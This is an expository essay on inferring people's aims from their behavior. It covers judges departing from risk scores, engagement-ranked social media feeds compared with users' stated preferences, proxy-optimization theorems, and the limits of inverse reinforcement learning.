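The best evidence that judges have aims of their own comes from sentencing. In 2002 Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no violent convictions. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and the score predicted who would get a new felony conviction within three years. People with low scores were recommended for an alternative such as probation, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

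*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail or prison than older ones. That difference is large, given that judges spared only 16% of people with high scores. They were also more lenient toward women and the unemployed.

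Young people reoffend more often, and the score already took that into account. Judges might still have known something about risk that the score missed, so Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk model from more detailed criminal histories. Its predictions did not help explain when judges departed from the official score. Their model also relied on written records, so this doesn't rule out that judges had better information from the courtroom. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and every state has a separate justice system for minors. Mercy seems a better explanation than judges failing to notice that young people reoffend more often.

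Judges' leniency toward young defendants limited how much the risk score could reduce crime. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and that full compliance would have raised it by 15. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the 2024 journal version, they call the judges' departures from the recommendations "suggestive of alternative objectives".

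Stevenson and Doleac could detect judges' leniency toward young defendants because the records included age. The same method would have missed leniency toward defendants who showed remorse, because the records did not include remorse. What a model learns about age also depends on what it is trained to predict. Virginia's developers trained their score on new convictions, which made youth count as a reason for prison. A model trained on the judges' sentences would have learned to treat youth as a reason for leniency.

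Changing what the model is trained to predict, as the maker of the health score did, would have a drawback here. Among high-scoring defendants, judges were about three percentage points less likely to show leniency to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. A model trained to copy the judges' sentences would learn this racial disparity along with their leniency.

Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders is relevant to the Philadelphia experiment. The score could only lengthen the sentences that the guidelines allowed, yet average sentences fell after Virginia introduced it. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. If so, judges may follow a risk tool for reasons that have little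 to do with how well it predicts.

### Error or mercy

Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people before trial as well, and they argue that earlier studies, including the New York one, may have overstated judges' errors. Kleinberg and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and chose to study bail rather than sentencing, because sentencing also involves deterrence, retribution and remorse. They wrote that it would be foolish to claim an improvement in sentencing based only on predictions of reoffending.

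Their model of the judges' decisions used age as an input, so it would have kept any leniency that judges usually showed the young, and it still did better than the judges. That leniency therefore can't account for that third of the potential gain. It could account for some of the rest, which came from ranking defendants by risk instead of by how judges usually treat them.

Other research leaves little doubt that judges are influenced by some factors that are not aims and that no judge would defend on reflection. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) describes a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly. The effect was larger among judges who had studied there.

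Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows what an analyst must assume before calling a decision a mistake. The analyst must say in advance which facts about a defendant may affect what the judge wants and which may matter only for predicting risk. Suppose a judge releases a 20-year-old with a 40% chance of missing court and jails a 45-year-old with a 30% chance. If age may affect the judge's aims, these decisions could reflect leniency toward the young. But if the judge jails one 20-year-old and releases another who is more likely to miss court, leniency toward the young can't explain the difference, and the analyst can look for an error.

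Using this kind of test, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate still depends on a normative assumption, because *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) defines mistakes relative to the judge's own preferences, which may include leniency for family circumstances. An analyst who allows for more preferences will find fewer mistakes in the same decisions.

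*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines bail rulings that simple models fail to predict. It covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers generated every simple decision tree that predicted the magistrate's rulings about as well as the best one did. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of rulings matched none of the trees' predictions. The researchers then read hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of these rulings. Every ruling in the sample involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the dataset lacked.

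So judges often had reasons for the rulings that looked arbitrary, though not necessarily good ones. This doesn't excuse the New York judges. A judge who knew about charges missing from the file should have predicted missed court dates better than a model without that information, but the New York judges did worse.

For the rest of the cases, small trees matched the magistrates' rulings 75% to 100% of the time. This is less impressive given that magistrates refused a personal bond (release without paying first) in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. The differences between magistrates are more informative. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.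 Some magistrates may aim to show mercy to the young, but not all of them do.

Risk scores seem to have changed judges' behavior very little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of such tools and found at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomized trial in which giving judges the scores had little effect on who was in jail. This could be because judges are stubborn or because they have aims that the scores leave out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when overriding a score makes a decision better or worse.

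### Learning from experts where they agree

If experts' decisions reflect an aim that the records omit, a developer can try to learn it from those decisions. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, tried this with a child abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. Existing tools predict whether the child will later go into foster care. That target misses children who are in danger but whose families could keep them safe if they got other help.

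De-Arteaga and colleagues first trained a model to predict the call workers' decisions, then looked for kinds of cases where many workers seemed to make the same choice. The final model learned from the workers' decisions in those cases and from foster care placements in the rest. It became significantly more precise at identifying the high-risk cases that the old target had missed.

The method relies on experts being right when they agree. They might share a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell which from the data alone. The method would also have less agreement to learn from in bail decisions if other courts resemble Harris County, where two magistrates with similar cases agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. A developer could train a model on one magistrate's more consistent rulings, but the model would then apply that magistrate's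 aims to other magistrates' defendants.

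## Clicks and viewing time used to rank social media feeds

People scrolling through a social media feed choose for themselves, whereas a judge decides what happens to someone else, for reasons that the court file may omit. The company that runs the feed also records nearly everything people do there. If choices reveal what people care about, these records should be good evidence of it.

### From a log to a ranking

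When a platform shows someone a post, it logs whether the person clicked, liked, replied, watched for 40 seconds or scrolled past. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) call any such action engagement in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop where staff from seven large platforms compared practices that companies mostly keep private. The log doesn't record why the person acted. Someone who likes a photo of a singer at an awards show might like the singer, the show or the dress.

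Each kind of action becomes a target. Engineers train a model on past cases to estimate how likely a given person is to like a given post, reply to it and so on. The system narrows the available posts to a set of candidates, as the 2025 review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes, and then ranks them. The core of the ranking is usually a weighted sum of the predictions:

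$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}} + w_{\text{reply}}\,p_{\text{reply}} + \dots$$

Here each $p$ is a predicted probability and each $w$ is a weight that the company chooses. The weights strongly affect the ranking. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X (formerly Twitter) has counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a sunset photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores $0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227$. An insulting post about a politician, with a 3% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores $0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30$ and ranks higher.

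*Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that the leaders of social media companies care most about long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, and would give up a lot of engagement to get more of it. So engagement is a proxy for retention, which is at best a proxy for whatever good the platform does its users. Engagement works fairly well as a proxy for retention. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. A company could easily conclude that people like the ranked feed better.

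### The impulsive self and the reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that that conclusion can be wrong even if the company only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

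Their model splits a user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen, and if the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self gets a chance to leave only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that it may get stuck there.

Four quantities determine what happens. While the reflective self is still interested, each post is worth $v$ to it on average. The time that a post takes up would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. After each post there is a probability $q$ that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability $p$ that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". The expected number of posts in a session, $T$, and the expected benefit to the reflective self, $S$, are then

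$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted. The second covers the part after she wanted to stop, when she gets nothing from the posts and loses the use of her time. If $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Two invented feeds both have $v = 3$ and $W = 1$. The first has $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0$, and the second has $q = 0.75$ and $p = 6/7$.

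| | Posts she wanted | Posts after she wanted to stop | Total posts | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Second feed | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

An engineer who looked only at average session length would see ten posts in both cases. The second user got a benefit of 8 from the four posts she wanted, then lost 6 of it by staying.

Testing new versions of the second feed could make it worse for the user. If the company started with no moreishness and kept each change that lengthened sessions, it could raise the average session from 4 posts to 12 while the user's benefit fell from 8 to zero. Any further increase in moreishness would make her quit, which would surprise the company because her engagement had risen at every step. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

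Engagement can also mislead when users have no impulsive self. For example, a long series of instructional videos holds people longer than one short video that solves their problem. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the value users get from the site. But a company can't tell from session lengths whether it is in that situation, and a more general proof extends this difficulty to all behavior.

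The company could tell the feeds in the table apart by asking users how many posts they had wanted to see. Users of the first feed would say about ten, and users of the second would say four. The company could also ask users after each session how worthwhile it was, then compare the answers with session length. In the first feed, longer sessions are always better, and a session of 20 posts is worth 40. In the second, the expected benefit peaks at about 3.4 for sessions of eight posts and is slightly below zero by 20 posts.

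Kleinberg and colleagues openly base their model on the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. This seems right in the chips example, but someone who planned to read about tax policy and spent the evening laughing at dog videos may not have made a mistake.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with users' answers to questions about tweets. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online work site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions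 about all of these tweets in random order.

The chronological tweets were included to separate the effect of the ranking from that of users' own choices, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets however the platform sorts them.

The engagement ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed typically varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The picked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, or to whichever side the author opposed, by 0.24 each. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would leave people happier and less angry, since contented users seem more likely to return. Participants reported more happiness, but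 also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

For each tweet, the researchers asked whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it. On this measure, the engagement ranking did better than the chronological list by 0.06 standard deviations overall, but worse by 0.18 on political tweets. So engagement did carry some information about what people wanted, but the overall improvement was small given how much data the ranking used.

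The researchers then simulated a third feed from the participants' answers. They scored a "yes" as 1, indifference as 0 and a "no" as −1, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the 20 or so that each person had rated. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, so a feed like this might reinforce what people already believe.

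Milli and colleagues avoided this cost in the simulation by breaking ties against hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. But the researchers chose that rule, and the participants' answers alone would not have produced it. A person may care about understanding her opponents and still say "no" to each of their tweets that she sees, so her twenty recorded preferences might conflict with that value.

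The simulation used only about 20 tweets per person, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen half of them, so civil tweets from the other political side may have been scarce. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds differed from an engagement-maximizing feed even more than random feeds did, but exposure to opposing political views did not drop. Participants also said they wanted politically diverse perspectives. The reduced exposure to opposing views that Milli and colleagues found may therefore depend on which posts are available and how researchers ask people about their preferences.

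### Likes, reposts and replies

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X and asked them to rate the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model labeled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then measured how well each person's ranking of the values matched the posts, on a scale from −1 (the reverse order) to 1 (the same order).

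Posts from the accounts that participants followed matched the participants' values moderately well, at 0.30. Among these posts, the ones that X's algorithm favored had a match of −0.15, so on average the algorithm promoted values that participants ranked low. The participants' own actions help explain this.

| Compared with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favored | −0.23 | −0.04 |
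| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The log contains a good deal of information about users' values, though no one at the company had asked about them. Follows, likes and reposts all give some indication of these values. Replies give almost none, yet X weights them heavily. A Democrat who replies to a post to argue with it may be defending her values, but the system will predict more replies from her and show her more posts of that kind. The log records some sign of users' values, but that information seems to be lost when the system weights each type of action.

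There is less evidence that replies cause the mismatch than that the mismatch exists. The data on likes, reposts and replies came from 149 participants over one day, and only 6.8% of it was replies. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs testing. In their replication, the algorithm's choices slightly matched Republicans' values (0.04) and again conflicted with Democrats' values.

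### How much an omitted value can cost

If a company never corrects its formula, the loss can keep growing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which a small example illustrates. Suppose a feed has 10 units of attention to divide between entertainment, $x$, and trustworthy news, $y$, so that $x + y = 10$. The user's utility, or how good the result is for her, is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra unit of either one helps her less than the unit before. The system maximizes only $x$.

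| Entertainment $x$ | News $y$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first, maximizing entertainment helps. A company that checked on its users while $x$ rose from 1 to 5 would have good reason to think it had found the right target. Past that point, the loss in $y$ outweighs each gain in $x$, and utility falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero.

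The theorem covers any number of things that people care about and any proxy that leaves out at least one of them. People must always want more of each thing, and limited resources must force trade-offs. The theorem also needs these conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, which means closed and bounded.)
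- Something that the proxy omits can fall far enough to do the damage. If a rule guaranteed the user one unit of news, her utility would never drop below 2.20.
- The proxy stays the same, and the system keeps pushing it toward its highest possible value.

Under these conditions, utility eventually falls below any given level, provided that what was omitted can fall low enough. A better optimization method would not prevent this.

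Real feeds don't clearly meet the second condition for a single user's enjoyment. In the two-selves model, a user's benefit can't fall below zero because she can quit. Quitting protects her less from a feed's effects on everyone else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommendation system includes the well-being of the community, which they describe as extremely hard to measure. Community well-being seems more likely to suffer a large loss than a single user's enjoyment.

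Companies also revise their formulas, so the third condition often fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can keep utility rising. At $x = 9$ and $y = 1$, a little more news adds nine times as much utility as the same amount of entertainment, so the designer should switch the target to news for a while. Their guarantee holds only if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the target. It also requires the designer to know what people care about most at each point, and engagement logs lack that information.

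### Adding surveys to the ranking

Some platforms try to get that information by asking a small random sample of users about a post, such as whether it was worth their time, much as chatbot companies invite users to give a thumbs-up. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used such surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research group at Georgetown University, says the practice is "far from pervasive" in content recommendation.

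Since few people answer survey questions, engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with real answers. People also respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the second question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

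Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports the largest recent test. Meta asked randomly chosen viewers of short videos how well a video matched their interests. When its older rules classified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time. With a model trained on the survey answers, agreement rose to 63.2%. Meta then added the new model's predictions to the ranking in a trial with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

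The survey model's inputs included the main ranking system's existing predictions of engagement. As with the health score, a better target let the engineers use information already in the data. The trial also suggests that Reels could still improve on both measures at once, so the company did not yet face the trade-off in the theorem.

It is less clear what companies do when the measures conflict. *Retentive Relevance* (2026), by another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues), compared three survey questions by how much the answers helped predict whether a person would return the next day. Without any survey, the team's model was right 78% of the time. Asking "Was this video worth your time?" left that figure at 78%, and asking about interests barely changed it. Asking how likely people were to come back for similar posts raised it to 83%, and the team built that question into the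 ranking.

Of the three survey questions, the one asking whether a video was worth the time comes closest to an endorsed preference, but a company that selects questions by how well they predict return visits would reject it. In a 14-day trial, the chosen question reduced reports of bad content and "not interested" clicks, and raised sessions per user by 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish longer-term value to users.

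Other field tests have judged success in similar ways. *MTRec* (2025) starts from the idea that a click doesn't mean a viewer was satisfied, and tries to infer satisfaction from behavior instead. In its test on a live video platform, average viewing time rose by about 7%, but a feed that was hard to stop watching would also have raised viewing time, even if it left viewers unsatisfied. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) is more convincing because both watch time and questionnaire answers improved in its seven-day trial.

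An experiment lasting a week or two may be too short to show the effects that matter. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of its checks on low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. This gives companies a selfish reason to look beyond clicks, but only to values that eventually affect whether people return.

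Ranking changes have barely moved broader measures such as well-being. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favor "meaningful social interaction", and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. Workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes are too small to detectably shift even satisfaction with the platform. One possible explanation is that feeds have little effect on how people's lives go. Another is that these experiments change one person's feed but leave everyone else's alone, so they miss any effect on what people post.

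Some researchers have tried asking people about their aims before ranking anything. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a browser extension that reorders a person's own Twitter feed using weights from a survey of their values. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants were interviewed about what they wanted to see, and the system built a feed from their answers. They preferred this feed to the baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. When other participants specified their feeds through a structured manual process, they preferred the result 33% of the time and the baseline 28% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The interview may have done better because it let people explain themselves in their own words, which buttons and rating scales don't allow. However, the comparison only measured which feed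 participants preferred when they saw it, and some might feel differently after using it for a month.

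## Inferring goals from behavior and from the state of the world

Interviews are slow, and most records contain only what people did. Inverse reinforcement learning is a general machine learning method for working backward from actions to goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation or action is. A program then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that get a high total score. The rule is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but much harder to write for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior instead, such as recordings of people cleaning tables, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

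Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers traded off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Economists have long used a closely related method. One team estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers when taxes on new cars were very high, then predicted what people would do under tax rates with little precedent in Denmark. A model that only copied the buyers' habits would have been of little use for those predictions.

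### Working backward from a choice

Any method of this kind needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Many methods assume that people usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option.

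Suppose a commuter takes the scenic road on 73% of days and the highway on the rest. If $\beta$ is 1, the scenic road is worth about 1 unit more to her than the highway. If $\beta$ is 2, it is worth about half a unit more. If $\beta$ is −1, she prefers the highway but usually takes the scenic road.

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine its value. A lifetime of this woman's commutes would identify $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in reward, but neither number separately. To learn which road she prefers, an observer has to assume that $\beta$ is positive, meaning that she tends to choose the road she prefers.

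### Any goal can fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function $R$ plus a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning skill and biases. Her policy $\pi$ lists what she would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't help. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function such that $p(R) = \pi$.

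Their first theorem states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. One such planner produces $\pi$ for every reward function, which proves the theorem.

Suppose Maria sets her alarm for six so she can run before work. She turns it off and goes back to sleep when she is alone, but gets up and runs when a friend is waiting outside. Most people would say she wants to be fit but gives in to tiredness when nobody is watching. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy equally well, and the table applies them to Maria.

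| Planner and reward function | What Maria wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | To be fit | Sensibly, except that she gives in to tiredness when alone |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did | To sleep when alone and run when a friend is waiting | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
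| Both signs reversed | To avoid exactly what she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All four rows predict every morning correctly, but they imply very different actions for an assistant. On the ordinary reading, the assistant might suggest that the friend come more often. On the greedy reading, it should leave Maria alone, and on the reversed reading, it should try to keep her in bed whenever the friend comes.

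A wrong guess can lead an assistant to do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far an assistant falls short of the best it could have done. If we assume nothing about the planner, then whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

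When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. The reversed reading of Maria looks contrived, so one might hope this preference would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity ($K$), the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

Any pair that fits Maria already contains her behavior, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A few more lines of code can then turn that behavior into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, they only have to say "ignore the reward and do this". For the greedy planner, they give a reward of 1 to any action that matches her behavior and 0 to every other action, then pick the highest. So for every pair that fits,

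$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{pair that fits}) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest explanation available.

The same goes for the ordinary reading and its opposite, in which Maria wants to be unfit and has a planner that works against her goals. Converting one into the other takes two minus signs, so we can hardly use simplicity to choose between them.

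These steps are close to a formal proof, but they don't show that simplicity favors a wrong answer. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the ordinary reading were the shortest explanation and a degenerate pair needed 20 more bits, the ordinary reading would be about a million times as likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the ordinary reading to be much longer than the degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture and argue for it mostly in words. A reading that people would accept has to include how strong each bias is, in whom and when. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes what each person would pay, but a reading of their goals also has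 to include how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and one person can give different explanations on different days, which suggests that this extra information isn't in the behavior. The argument is plausible, but a full proof would need an exact definition of a reasonable reading, and finding that definition would nearly solve the original problem.

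The result also depends on the language in which the programs are written. In a language designed so that the single character 0 stands for the ordinary reading of Maria and every other reading takes millions of characters, preferring simplicity would give the right answer. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra code is short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This gap in the proof gives an observer little practical help, since designing a language to favor the right reading would require already knowing which reading was right.

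### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions. One might be that people who set an alarm usually mean to get up. Another might be that what Maria says in the evening about her plans counts for more than what she does at six in the morning.

They present their result as a case of the philosopher David Hume's problem that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is. The match isn't perfect, because what Maria wants seems to be a fact about her. But anyone who calls her morning in bed a lapse is saying that she should have acted differently by her own standards, and no list of her actions includes that judgment. The two-selves model of social media users depends on a similar judgment, that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. The economists who counted judges' errors also had to make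 one, because they first had to decide which facts a judge may care about.

How an agent reaches its decisions can also be evidence of its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to identify her goal by checking in her code whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the labels in the code are accurate, and a human brain has no such labels.

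A common reply is that people constantly infer each other's goals and mostly agree. Almost anyone who heard about Maria's alarm would give the ordinary reading. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They hope that a small set of such assumptions would let a system infer the rest from data. On this view, their theorem shows what developers have to add and does not rule out learning values from behavior.

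How far this helps depends on how widely people agree. They probably agree about alarms and shortcuts, but they would agree much less about a woman who gives up her career to look after her parents. Some would say she is living by her values, and others that she is giving in to pressure. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which choice was rational even for simple gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

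### What partial rationality can identify

Other researchers have worked out how much an observer could learn by assuming that people are at least roughly rational. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider unlimited data from a person who chooses according to the formula above, with $\beta$ known. They prove that the data would determine her reward function except for two kinds of change. Her reward function is therefore partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrows it down to a set of possible functions but not to a single one.

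The first kind of change moves reward to an earlier or later point without affecting which choice is best. It works like a loan that a customer receives on entering a shop and pays back on leaving. In symbols,

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the person goes from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by action $a$, $\Phi$ is the size of the loan in each situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

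The second kind of change involves actions whose outcomes depend on luck. Her choices show only the average reward over the possible outcomes of each action. In an invented example, two people decide each day whether to leave their umbrella at home, and taking it always scores 0.

| | Dry walk without umbrella | Wet walk without umbrella | Average if it rains on half of days | Average if it rains on 90% of days |
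|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | −2 | 1 | −1.4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a town where it rains on half the days, Ana and Ben behave identically. With $\beta = 1$, each leaves the umbrella at home on about 73% of days, so an observer could never learn from their behavior there that Ana hates getting wet. This does no harm while they stay in the town, because the same advice suits both. But if they move to a city where it rains on 90% of days, Ana should take the umbrella and Ben still shouldn't.

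Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusions more generally. For most of the kinds of data they studied, the leftover ambiguity doesn't matter to a system that only needs the best behavior in the same environment. In a new environment where actions have different chances of success, the observer may know almost nothing about the rewards that matter. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, as a few months in the rainy city would for Ana and Ben.

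These results assume that the observer has the right formula for how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect any such formula to be somewhat wrong. Most methods, for example, assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, but psychologists find that people give extra weight to what is immediate. This would explain why Maria's plans change between evening and morning. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong formula led to large errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors shrank as the formula improved. So an observer may not need a complete theory of human irrationality to learn something useful about people's goals.

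Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. In an example from *Data for IRL*, a blog post that summarizes a research project, someone walks the long way because she has never heard of the shortcut. An observer who assumes she knew about it will conclude she enjoys something along the longer route. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends partial identifiability to such cases. It examines how much behavior reveals about an agent's beliefs about how the world works, and what the agent might do in new situations given the beliefs consistent with that behavior.

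### Biases that watching cannot reveal

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that even a simple bias can be impossible to detect. The paper studies someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the outcome of each choice. The observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

Suppose a woman eats out every week at one of two restaurants. The first serves a good meal 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. She remembers every good meal as good, but she also remembers half of the bad ones as good. She therefore remembers 80% of her meals at the first restaurant and 70% at the second as good. Biechy and colleagues prove that her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased woman whose two restaurants really do serve good meals 80% and 70% of the time, provided that both women start with the same beliefs and learn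 in the same way. An observer who doesn't know how good the restaurants are can only guess which woman is which, even after a thousand weeks.

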